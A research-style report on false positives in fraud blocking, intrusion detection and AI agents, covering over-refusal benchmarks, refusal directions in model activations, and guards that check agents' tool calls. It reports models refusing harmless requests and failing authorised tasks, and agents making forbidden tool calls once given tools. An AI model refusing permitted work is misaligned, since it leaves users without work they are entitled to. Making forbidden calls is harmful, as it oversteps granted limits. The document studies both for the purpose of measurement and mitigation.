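# When Harmless Inputs Set Off Automated Action: False Positives in Moderation, Fraud Blocking and AI Agents

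## What it means for a system to act on a false match

A false positive is a harmless case that an automated system treats as harmful. A spam filter produces one when it sends a friend's email to the junk folder. Programs that delete posts, decline card payments, block commands on a computer or report people to the authorities produce them too. Developers build or train these programs to act on certain signs of harm, which harmless inputs sometimes show as well. How much a mistake matters depends largely on what the software does next. A wrong label in a database may hurt nobody, but one that freezes a bank account immediately cuts the owner off from their money. In this report, a forceful action is one that does someone real harm, such as a block, a ban, a freeze, a deletion or a report to the police.

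### From a payment to a refusal

In *Credit card frozen while traveling?*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott (2026) describes an ordinary case. Just after flying from Auckland to Wellington, he tried to buy a cinnamon roll at an airport bakery. Within seconds, his bank declined the payment and sent urgent texts telling him to call. His credit card, debit card and bank account all stopped working. An agent restored his access three hours later.

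Details differ from bank to bank, but most of the steps that lead to a refused card payment are much the same. The software starts with a record of the payment. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017), which used about three years of data from the Spanish bank BBVA, lists some of the contents of such a record, including the amount, time and currency, the type of merchant and its country, whether the customer was present, and whether the terminal can print. Little of this means much by itself, so the software computes features, which are quantities that summarise the payment and the card's past, such as the average amount spent, the average gap between purchases and the number of countries where the card has been used. Another feature is the average hour of the day at which the card is used, because a purchase at a very different hour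 might point to a thief, though it might also come from the cardholder travelling in a distant time zone.

A classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category, then turns the features into a score. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. A model trained on past payments gives each new payment a number between 0 and 1, typically its estimate of the probability of fraud. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and in practice the threshold is part of a set of hand-written rules. For example, one rule might accept any payment that scores below 0.5, while another might decline payments above an amount considered risky. Because a single payment can trigger conflicting rules, each rule has a priority, and the system follows the triggered rule with the highest priority.

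A system's trigger condition is the set of features that lead it to take a forceful action. Its action policy is the whole mapping from inputs to actions. Programmers can write both as rules, or a model can learn them from examples. Early fraud systems relied almost entirely on written rules, and Wedge and colleagues give the typical example of checking whether a transaction is happening in a different country. Both a thief abroad and a tourist meet that condition. The tourist is a look-alike, a harmless input that shares the features of the trigger condition. If the system has only those features to go on, it cannot treat the two differently.

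### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Suppose a bank processes 1,000 card payments from abroad, 10 of them made by thieves. The bank's software declines 29 payments, 9 of them fraudulent and 20 genuine. Each of the 1,000 payments falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it was genuine and whether the software declined it.

| | The payment is a theft | The payment is genuine |
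|---|---|---|
| **The system declines it** | True positive: 9 | False positive: 20 |
| **The system accepts it** | False negative: 1 | True negative: 970 |

Such a table is usually called a confusion matrix, which Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains with a spam filter. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the case. A false negative, the opposite error to a false positive, is a harmful case that the system lets through.

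The table gives three rates. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 9 of 29, or about 31%.

The last two figures look as if they could not belong to the same system, but they divide by different totals. An honest customer runs a 2% risk of a refusal, which sounds tolerable. Yet among the customers whose payments the bank has just refused, 69% are honest. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone tests them. At a base rate of 1%, genuine payments outnumber thefts so heavily that a thin slice of the genuine ones is larger than nearly all of the thefts. (Bayes' theorem states the general relation.)

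Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The software in the table gives the right answer for 979 payments out of 1,000. Software that accepted every payment would be right 990 times but catch no fraud. This is one reason Google advises against judging a classifier by accuracy when one category is much rarer than the other.

With a less accurate detector, almost all alarms can be false. In *Intrusion Detection*, a computer security lecture at the University of Texas, Young supposes that attacks make up 1% of network traffic and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of valid connections. Out of 1,000 connections, it raises 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

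Real payments show the same pattern. Wedge and colleagues tested a new model on 1.852 million BBVA transactions, with the threshold set to catch about 89% of the fraud. Its false positive rate was 2.96% and its precision was 0.41, so roughly six in ten of the payments it flagged were genuine. This was still a large improvement on the bank's existing system, which had a precision of about 0.12 while catching the same share of fraud. The test conditions were also fairly favorable, because every card in the sample had at least one fraud. This raised the fraud rate to about 2.3% of transactions, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full record of some 900 million.

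Industry writing often uses "false positive rate" differently, which can badly mislead readers. According to McKinsey's *Guardrails for growth*, many institutions have false positive rates "in the high 90s", and the best are in the 60s. These figures make sense as the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus precision), because card payments would hardly work if that many genuine payments were flagged. Elliott also reads the high-90s figure this way, as perhaps 19 legitimate purchases flagged for every real fraud.

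Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. In Google's example, a filter scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally sends less legitimate mail to the spam folder but lets more spam through. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and in simple cases a short formula can set it.

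### Alerting, blocking and acting outward

A flag does not always lead to a refusal. The rules that Aparício and colleagues describe return one of three results: accept, decline or alert. An alert sends the payment to an analyst, who investigates and makes the final decision. When scoring a rule, Aparício and colleagues count an alert on a genuine payment as a false positive, just as they do a decline. This is reasonable, since a needless alert takes up an analyst's time and delays an honest payment, but it treats a delayed payment the same as a declined one, and the two are very different for the customer.

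Computer security has long separated detecting a match from acting on it. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, distinguishes a detection system, which monitors a network for signs of an attack, from a prevention system, which can also try to stop the attack. Administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. Depending on that setting, the same software at the same threshold may respond to the same match by logging it or by cutting the connection.

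A block, such as a filter or a declined payment, stops only the event that triggered it. A mistaken block still harms someone, but the customer can often try again or use another card. (Wedge and colleagues, estimating the cost of wrong refusals, assumed that half of the sales would go through on a second try.) A system acts outward when it changes something beyond the triggering event, for instance by locking an account or sending a report to the police. Elliott's bank did both. It blocked his payment for the cinnamon roll, and it acted outward by locking his debit card and bank account, which left him without access to his money for three hours.

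Blacklists are a less visible version of the same thing. Aparício and colleagues describe rules that add a user, email address or card to a list once a payment looks fraudulent. The system then promptly declines that customer's future payments, so one false match also blocks purchases that might have looked innocent on their own.

The line between blocking and acting outward is not sharp, because the harm of a block depends on what it stops. Elliott also tells of Matan Korin, a Canadian businessman whose bank rejected a hotel payment in Chicago as suspicious. Korin could not pay for his hotel or his car until he resolved the problem with the bank hours later. Still, a designer who limits a system to blocking at least limits what its mistakes can affect.

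### No one between the match and the harm

When a match raises an alert, a person can review it before any harm follows. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how a fraud specialist searches internal and external data and past patterns, and may contact the account's owner to ask about the transaction. Asking Elliott whether he had just tried to buy a pastry in Wellington would probably have resolved his case.

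Such work is too slow and expensive to do before every payment. Wedge and colleagues note that a large bank may need between 10 and 100 predictions a second, each within milliseconds. The software therefore refuses payments without human review, and people get involved afterwards, if the customer can reach them. One of the bank's representatives transferred Elliott to a dial tone, another hung up, and a third told him that his only option was to visit the bank in person with his ID.

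The same error rates have different consequences when a system acts without human review. If an analyst checks each flag before anything happens, low precision mostly wastes the analyst's time. Without that check, the false positives in the table become 20 honest people whose cards are refused. Human review also has weaknesses. Aparício and colleagues point out that reviewers make errors, and Young warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detection system or switch it off. A reviewer who approves every flag without looking adds very little. Still, a reviewer can consider facts that were not used to calculate the score.

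### AI agents and tool calls

AI agents extend automated action from narrow jobs such as scoring payments to almost anything a computer can do. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The software developer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

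A tool call is the step at which the model's output becomes an action. The developer first describes the available tools to the model, such as a function that looks up the weather or one that sends an email. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that when the model selects a tool, it returns a structured request, and the developer's code carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the code returns a temperature of 25 degrees and the model then writes a sentence about the weather in Paris. An agent repeats this cycle, choosing each new call based on the last result.

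The mechanism is the same whether the call looks up a temperature, deletes a folder or writes to a regulator. NIST focuses its inquiry on agents that can "affect external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself, and it notes that organisations can deploy agents with little to no human oversight. Such an agent can make these changes without anyone checking first.

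An agent's action policy is also harder to inspect than a bank's. A bank can read its rule about foreign countries and delete it. But when an agent reads a company's invoices and can send email, there is no written rule for which invoices look enough like fraud to email someone about, unless the developer has given explicit instructions. What triggers an email depends on what the model learned in training, and people discover the triggers mostly by watching what the agent does.

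Ordinary code carries out each of an agent's tool calls, so developers can add a check just before the call runs. One such check is a guard, a classifier that examines the proposed action and can block it, much as a payment filter blocks a purchase. Guards also produce false positives, blocking harmless commands. The model itself may also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. Both errors leave the user's work undone. When the agent mistakes an innocent situation for a crime and uses its tools to intervene, the mistake can harm someone who never used the agent.

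## Why harmless inputs match what a system was trained to act on

Three things can produce a false match, and each calls for a different remedy.

A harmless input can share words with the harmful inputs a system was trained to act on, even though its meaning is different. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The user wants to stop a running program written in Python, but the words "kill" and "Python" could also appear in a question about killing a snake. The wording of the full question shows that it is harmless, so a better classifier could get it right without further context.

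In other cases, the input does contain the worrying feature but lacks the context that would excuse it. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods wants the same list a shoplifter would. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a version of this request in which the user first explains that they run a small shop, and treats it as one a model should answer. Without that explanation, no classifier could tell the shopkeeper from the thief by the text alone. The system would need to ask the user or check some other record.

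Finally, a truly unusual event can have an innocent cause. Elliott's purchase at the airport in Wellington was unusual for his card because he had just flown there. A system that measures how far a payment departs from a customer's habits will also flag the first sofa someone buys in ten years, or purchases made at odd hours by a customer who has started working nights. These payments are in fact rare, but the payment record usually doesn't include what explains them, such as a plane ticket or a new job.

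It is not always obvious which of these has happened. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes two rival explanations for why language models refuse harmless requests. Some researchers think the models focus too much on particular harmful words, which would make over-refusal a surface match. Others think the refused requests are ambiguous without more context. Both probably occur, but more training can substantially reduce only the surface matches.

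### How training teaches the wrong feature

Systems react to surface features largely because of their training examples. Developers can collect harmful examples in bulk, and ordinary harmless ones even more easily. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, called look-alikes or near neighbours, are much scarcer, because somebody has to think of them or wait for users to complain. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, and the model can fit them using any feature that separates harmful from harmless. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a simple feature that works on the training examples but is not the one the developers cared about.

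Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 messages. The 100 harmful ones are all about violence, and all contain the word "kill". The 900 harmless ones are about recipes, homework and holidays, and none contains it. A classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights can score perfectly by putting a large weight on "kill" and ignoring every other word. A classifier that worked out whether the writer wants to hurt someone would also score perfectly, so the training data doesn't favour this harder rule over the one-word rule.

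Now the developer installs the one-word classifier on a programming forum with 10,000 messages. Ten are harmful. Six of those contain "kill", and the other four use words such as "poison". In another 200 messages, users ask how to kill a process. The classifier flags 206 messages, of which only six are harmful, so its precision falls from 100% to about 3%. Its recall falls from 100% to 60% because it misses four of the ten harmful messages. Testing it on spare messages from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works perfectly on those too.

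The obvious repair is to add some near neighbours. If the developer adds 20 questions about killing processes, labelled harmless, the one-word rule makes 20 mistakes and training will move the classifier away from it. It may not move far, though. A rule that flags "kill" unless "process" also appears fits all 1,020 messages, and it would still flag a gardener who wants to kill weeds. Near neighbours have to be varied enough to defeat the next shortcut as well as the first. (A keyword filter has the same flaw by construction, since somebody wrote the one-word rule by hand.)

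Language models are far more complicated than this, but something similar happens when developers teach them to refuse. Developers often do this by fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The training examples included no harmless look-alikes. As the models refused more of the harmful prompts, they also refused more of the look-alikes, with refusal rates passing 20%.

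The explanation they offer concerns how one training step spreads. Training the model to refuse a prompt x also changes the probability that it refuses some other prompt x′, by an amount roughly proportional to the similarity K between the two:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K compares the gradients for two prompts, which describe how the model's output on each would change as its parameters change. If the gradients are nearly aligned, a training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues estimated K for small sets of 25 prompts and found it high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them. It stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so the standard method did not separate the two. Some of the effect spread to prompts that did not resemble harmful ones. In one run, the probability of refusing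 to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily rose to about 10%.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests learns to react to more than the dangerous words in them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Most of that request is innocent: making a video, endorsing a product, asking for help. But because the training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model learns to associate the innocent parts with refusal too.

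To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the innocent parts remained. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve them. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 from which someone had removed the safety behaviour refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, it refused 71%. Looser paraphrases that dropped several of the original details brought the figure down to 45%. The refusals therefore depended on closeness to the harmful examples, as the shortcut explanation predicts. (With harmful examples alone, the model refused all of the rewritten prompts, but a model that trains on nothing but refusals could hardly do otherwise.)

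### Measuring over-refusal

The simplest way to measure over-refusal is to write harmless prompts that look harmful and count the refusals. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs harmful prompts for comparison.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) became a model for later tests. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. The researchers then changed the safe prompts as little as possible to make them unsafe, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. This produced 200 unsafe prompts rather than 250, because some were the counterpart of two safe prompts. Three of the researchers read and labelled the models' answers.

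Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused to say where to buy a can of Coke. It did worst on prompts that stated a harmless setting, fully refusing 24 of 25, often after acknowledging that the question was about a game. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Without Meta's original system prompt, which gave the model standing instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested, a failure the unsafe prompts were included to detect.

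Handwritten prompts are slow to make, and newer models soon learned to answer these. By 2024, Llama 3 could answer nearly all 250. Cui and colleagues automated the work. One language model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless look-alikes, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts as a check. The hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Cui and colleagues also estimate that if 10% of the candidates were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts accepted by the vote still would be.

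Studies disagree on whether making a model safer also makes it refuse more harmless prompts. One study of 32 models found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones.

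| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off, but Qwen did well on both counts and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. The disagreement with Cui and colleagues is probably due in part to how safety was defined. They measured it as the share of harmful prompts that a model rejects, so a model that often refuses prompts of every kind scores high on both of their measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe content as a failure, and a model can answer a harmful prompt without producing any. The studies also tested different sets of models. Either way, a developer cannot take a high refusal rate as a sign that a model is safe.

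The audit also found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. When one user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Hateful training examples often name the groups they target, so a model can easily learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate.

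For agents, the missing context matters more, because whether an action is allowed often depends on facts the agent learns only partway through a task. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 families of tasks. Each family has four versions that use the same tools and much the same steps: one openly harmful, one harmful but routine-looking, one ordinary, and one risky-looking but authorised. Language-model judges examined both the agent's actions and the state it left behind.

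Recent models blocked harmful tasks well but completed authorised ones poorly. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the harmful tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Kimi K3 had the best balance, blocking 99.5% and completing 58.7%. A version of Qwen3.8 with its safety training removed completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, which suggests that most of them were feasible, but it blocked only 66.4% of the harmful ones.

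These figures need some care, partly because an unfinished task is not always a refusal. The small model SmolLM3-3B completed 4.6% of the risky-looking tasks, but it handled only 2.6% of all the tasks correctly, so it plainly lacked competence. The tasks were also synthetic, and Yang and colleagues chose them to be hard. Human and automatic scores for helpfulness agreed within one point in 91% of comparisons, but on a scale from 0 to 3 one point can be the difference between a pass and a fail. Even so, for 16 of the 17 set-ups they tested, the most common way to fail a matched pair was to block the harmful task and also fail the authorised one. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another benchmark for agents, also separates justified refusals from over-refusals, using a language model to judge cases that policy and authorisation checks do not settle.

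### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for the trigger condition inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A list of several thousand numbers can represent a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to some property of the text.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal by simple subtraction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each set at a given layer and position, and took the difference:

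r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Arditi and colleagues repeated this at many layers and positions and kept the vector that worked best. Adding this vector, r, to the activations for a harmless prompt moves them towards the harmful average. When the researchers did this in 13 open models, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, would normally list the health benefits of yoga. With the vector added, it declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous and might strain the body. The added vector caused that refusal, so the reason a model gives for refusing may not reflect the actual cause.

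Refusal involves more than a single direction in a model's activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and both approached 100%. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. This is discouraging for anyone who wants fewer false positives, because steering of this kind works like moving a threshold and cannot make the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts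 from harmless ones.

### A different threshold when tools are present

A model's effective threshold for refusing a request also depends on the setting. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could call tools. All eight refused less often with tools. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell the most, from 94% to 10%, and Gemma-4-12B's fell the least, from 94% to 78%. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even with instructions to reply in plain English.

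The models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness from conversation, again by subtracting averages, and measured how far each request's activations lay along it. With tools present, given one request of each kind, this measure ranked the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. However, the refusal threshold, which they defined as the harmfulness reading at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools in all eight models. In conversation, the threshold for five of the models was below the readings for every harmful request in the test.

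Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusals only for harmful requests, so their results do not show that models with tools produce fewer false positives. The low completion rates that Yang and colleagues found for authorised tasks suggest that they produce more, at least for the newer and larger models. It is safer to conclude that an over-refusal rate measured in a chat window does not carry over to the same model working as an agent.

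If tools raise the threshold, an obvious response is to push the model back towards refusal. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using five open-weight models with simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. Short programs checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. Gupta and colleagues then added the refusal direction to the activations at increasing strengths.

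Strong steering stopped unsafe calls mainly by stopping calls in general, and no strength in any of the models removed nearly all of the unsafe calls without heavy damage elsewhere. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. In Qwen3-14B, half of the outputs had degenerated into repetition or gibberish by that point. At the highest strength that left Qwen's output readable, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and tool use fell from 66% to 48% of harmless requests. Gentle steering sometimes gave a good tradeoff. In Mistral, it cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no loss of harmless tool use.

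Some of the damage may come from the directions used, and better-chosen ones might do less. Only one of the five passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to confirm that a direction has little effect on harmless prompts, and adding the direction at its natural strength produced almost no refusals in Mistral or Gemma. But the result agrees with what Joad and colleagues found in chat, and most of the calls that remained after steering were still unsafe.

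### Training on near neighbours

The alternative to moving the threshold is to train the model to distinguish harmless look-alikes from harmful inputs. Lu and colleagues added a stage for this before the usual safety training. Using 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, they trained each model to make its internal activations for the two groups more different. This is contrastive training, in which a model learns partly from comparisons between examples. The later layers stayed fixed during this stage. Because the two groups then overlapped less, teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts during ordinary safety training had less effect on how it responded to the look-alikes.

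Xue and colleagues changed the harmless part of the training data instead. This part usually consists of general instructions, and their comparison used about 22,000 of them. They replaced these with 248 examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to correct the agent's reasoning just before each action, without changing the agent itself. The training examples included reasoning about to lead to harm, reasoning about to lead to a needless refusal, and sound reasoning that the second model should leave as it was.

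In the table, "before" refers to standard safety training in the work of Lu and Xue and their colleagues, and to the agent without its corrector in the work of Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Model | Harmless cases refused or not completed, before → after | Harmful cases missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive stage (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
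| Matched harmless examples (Xue and colleagues) | Llama 3, fine-tuning | 99.9% → 59% | 1.4% → 8% |
| | Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 98% → 57% | 8% → 25% |
| Reasoning corrector (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 71% → 42% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55% → 37% | 18% → 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so the methods can't be compared directly. In every row, though, results in the harmless column are much better. The change in missed harm ranges from a clear reduction to an almost sixfold increase.

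The contrastive stage added only one or two unsafe answers per hundred harmful prompts, and safety improved in the smallest model that Lu and colleagues tried. But Llama-3-8B's score on one test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 45% to 39%, and an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of the conventionally trained model only 46% of the time. Adding the XSTest look-alikes to the ordinary training data helped much less. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on the same test from 66% to 47% and left Llama's unchanged, perhaps because 250 examples among 21,000 still leave the model plenty of shortcuts.

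Xue and colleagues report the largest gains, but from a weak starting point. Their conventionally trained Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the matched examples brought this down to 1%. Models that Lu and colleagues trained on a similar mixture of general data did much better, so a developer with a better starting point should expect a smaller improvement. The rise in missed harm may be overstated, because Xue and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless to the attacker. The closeness of the examples also matters. When looser paraphrases replaced the closest near neighbours, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests instead of 21%, and missed about 4% of harmful ones instead of 8%.

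The corrector from Yang and colleagues has the best results. Averaged over ten set-ups, it raised the completion of authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points and the blocking of disguised harm by 5.4. Training on both kinds of error seems to have made the difference. When an untrained model rewrote GPT-5.5's reasoning, the agent completed more authorised tasks (47%, up from 29%) but let through 12% of the disguised harm, up from almost none. The trained corrector also lowered GPT-5.5's safety score over all four versions of the tasks from 99.4% to 95.5%, which the table does not show. GPT-5.5's results on disguised harm did not change, so the extra failures must have come from the other three versions.

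All of these methods depend on some difference between harmful and harmless cases that the model can learn to use. An agent can sometimes find that difference by looking up a permission before it acts. The question about shoplifting methods, asked without context, contains no such difference, so whether a system should answer it depends on how many of the people who ask are thieves and how much harm each mistake would do.

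## How rare harm makes most alarms false

The share of thieves among people who ask about shoplifting is a base rate. An alarm's precision depends on both the base rate and the quality of the detector, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation.

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share b of all cases is harmful, and the system flags a share r of those, so true alarms make up b × r of all cases. The other 1 − b are harmless, and the system flags a share f of those, so false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

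precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the bank with 10 thefts in 1,000 foreign payments, b is 1%, r is 90% and f is about 2%. True alarms are 0.9% of payments and false alarms are 2%, so precision is 0.9/2.9, the same 31% as before.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, the ratio of harmful cases to harmless ones. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives:

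odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor, the prior odds, is the ratio of harmful to harmless cases before any test. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. The bank's software has a likelihood ratio of about 45, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 9 to 20. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 for even half of its alarms to be right.

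### Axelsson's million records

Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to software that detects attacks on computers. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Attackers try to break in twice a day, and each attempt leaves traces in 10 records. So 20 in every 1,000,000 records show signs of an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

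| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

If about 2 in 100,000 events are attacks, a third of the alarms will be false even when the software catches every attack and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless events. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, 98% of the alarms will be false.

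Recall has little effect on precision. Software that misses 30% of the attacks has a precision of 58% instead of 66%. Raising recall from 70% to 100% improves the likelihood ratio by a factor of only about 1.4, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves it by a factor of 100. Recall still matters because a missed attack does its damage whatever the precision is. Axelsson concluded that designers should compare false alarms with the number of attacks they expect to catch, not with the number of harmless events. A hundred false alarms are only 0.1% of 100,000 events, but they far outnumber the real alarms if there are only two attacks to catch.

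He then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors, using the best figures where the tests gave a range. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to the standard, though Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to other environments. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. At Axelsson's site, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

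The analysis is weakest in its inputs. Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective and that assuming 10 records per intrusion avoided a real problem. An intruder who works for days under a stolen identity leaves many more traces. If each intrusion affected 1,000 records instead of 10, and the software classified each record separately, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 66% precision. But most of the true alarms would be repeats about the same two intruders.

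Axelsson also had to guess how many false alarms a person can tolerate. Nobody had tested this on computer security staff, so he used studies of power stations and mills and took 50% as a generous limit. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later reported a similar test with 51 volunteers, recruited largely through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university. The volunteers reviewed alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass on to a senior analyst. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. Both groups passed on similar shares of the true alarms, with no statistically significant difference. The second group took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its decisions was 33%, compared with 80% in the first.

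Bayes' theorem predicts most of that fall in precision from the lower base rate, even if false alarms don't cloud people's judgement. On average, the first group passed on 78% of the true alarms and roughly 20% of the false ones. At those rates, they would have had a precision of about 39% on the second group's alarms. The second group averaged 42%, and both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, so the volunteers seem to have been about equally skilled in both conditions. However, an hour in a computer lab is weak evidence of whether someone would start ignoring alarms after a year.

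### One guard and 200 actions

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the guard on the company's coding agent had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and a recall of 83% on 52 dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is about 208, far better than the bank's.

How often the agent attempts something out of bounds is unknown. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 checked actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be out of bounds, and the guard would block 83 of them. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. That share would rise to 68% if 1 action in 100 were out of bounds and fall to 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

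Serious misbehaviour may be at the rare end of that range, judging by figures from OpenAI. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, at most 1 in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. But this rate is for whole conversations, not single actions, and a guard may also have to stop smaller oversteps that are too minor to trigger these alerts.

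A small error rate also adds up over a long task. If each harmless call has a probability f of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n calls is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

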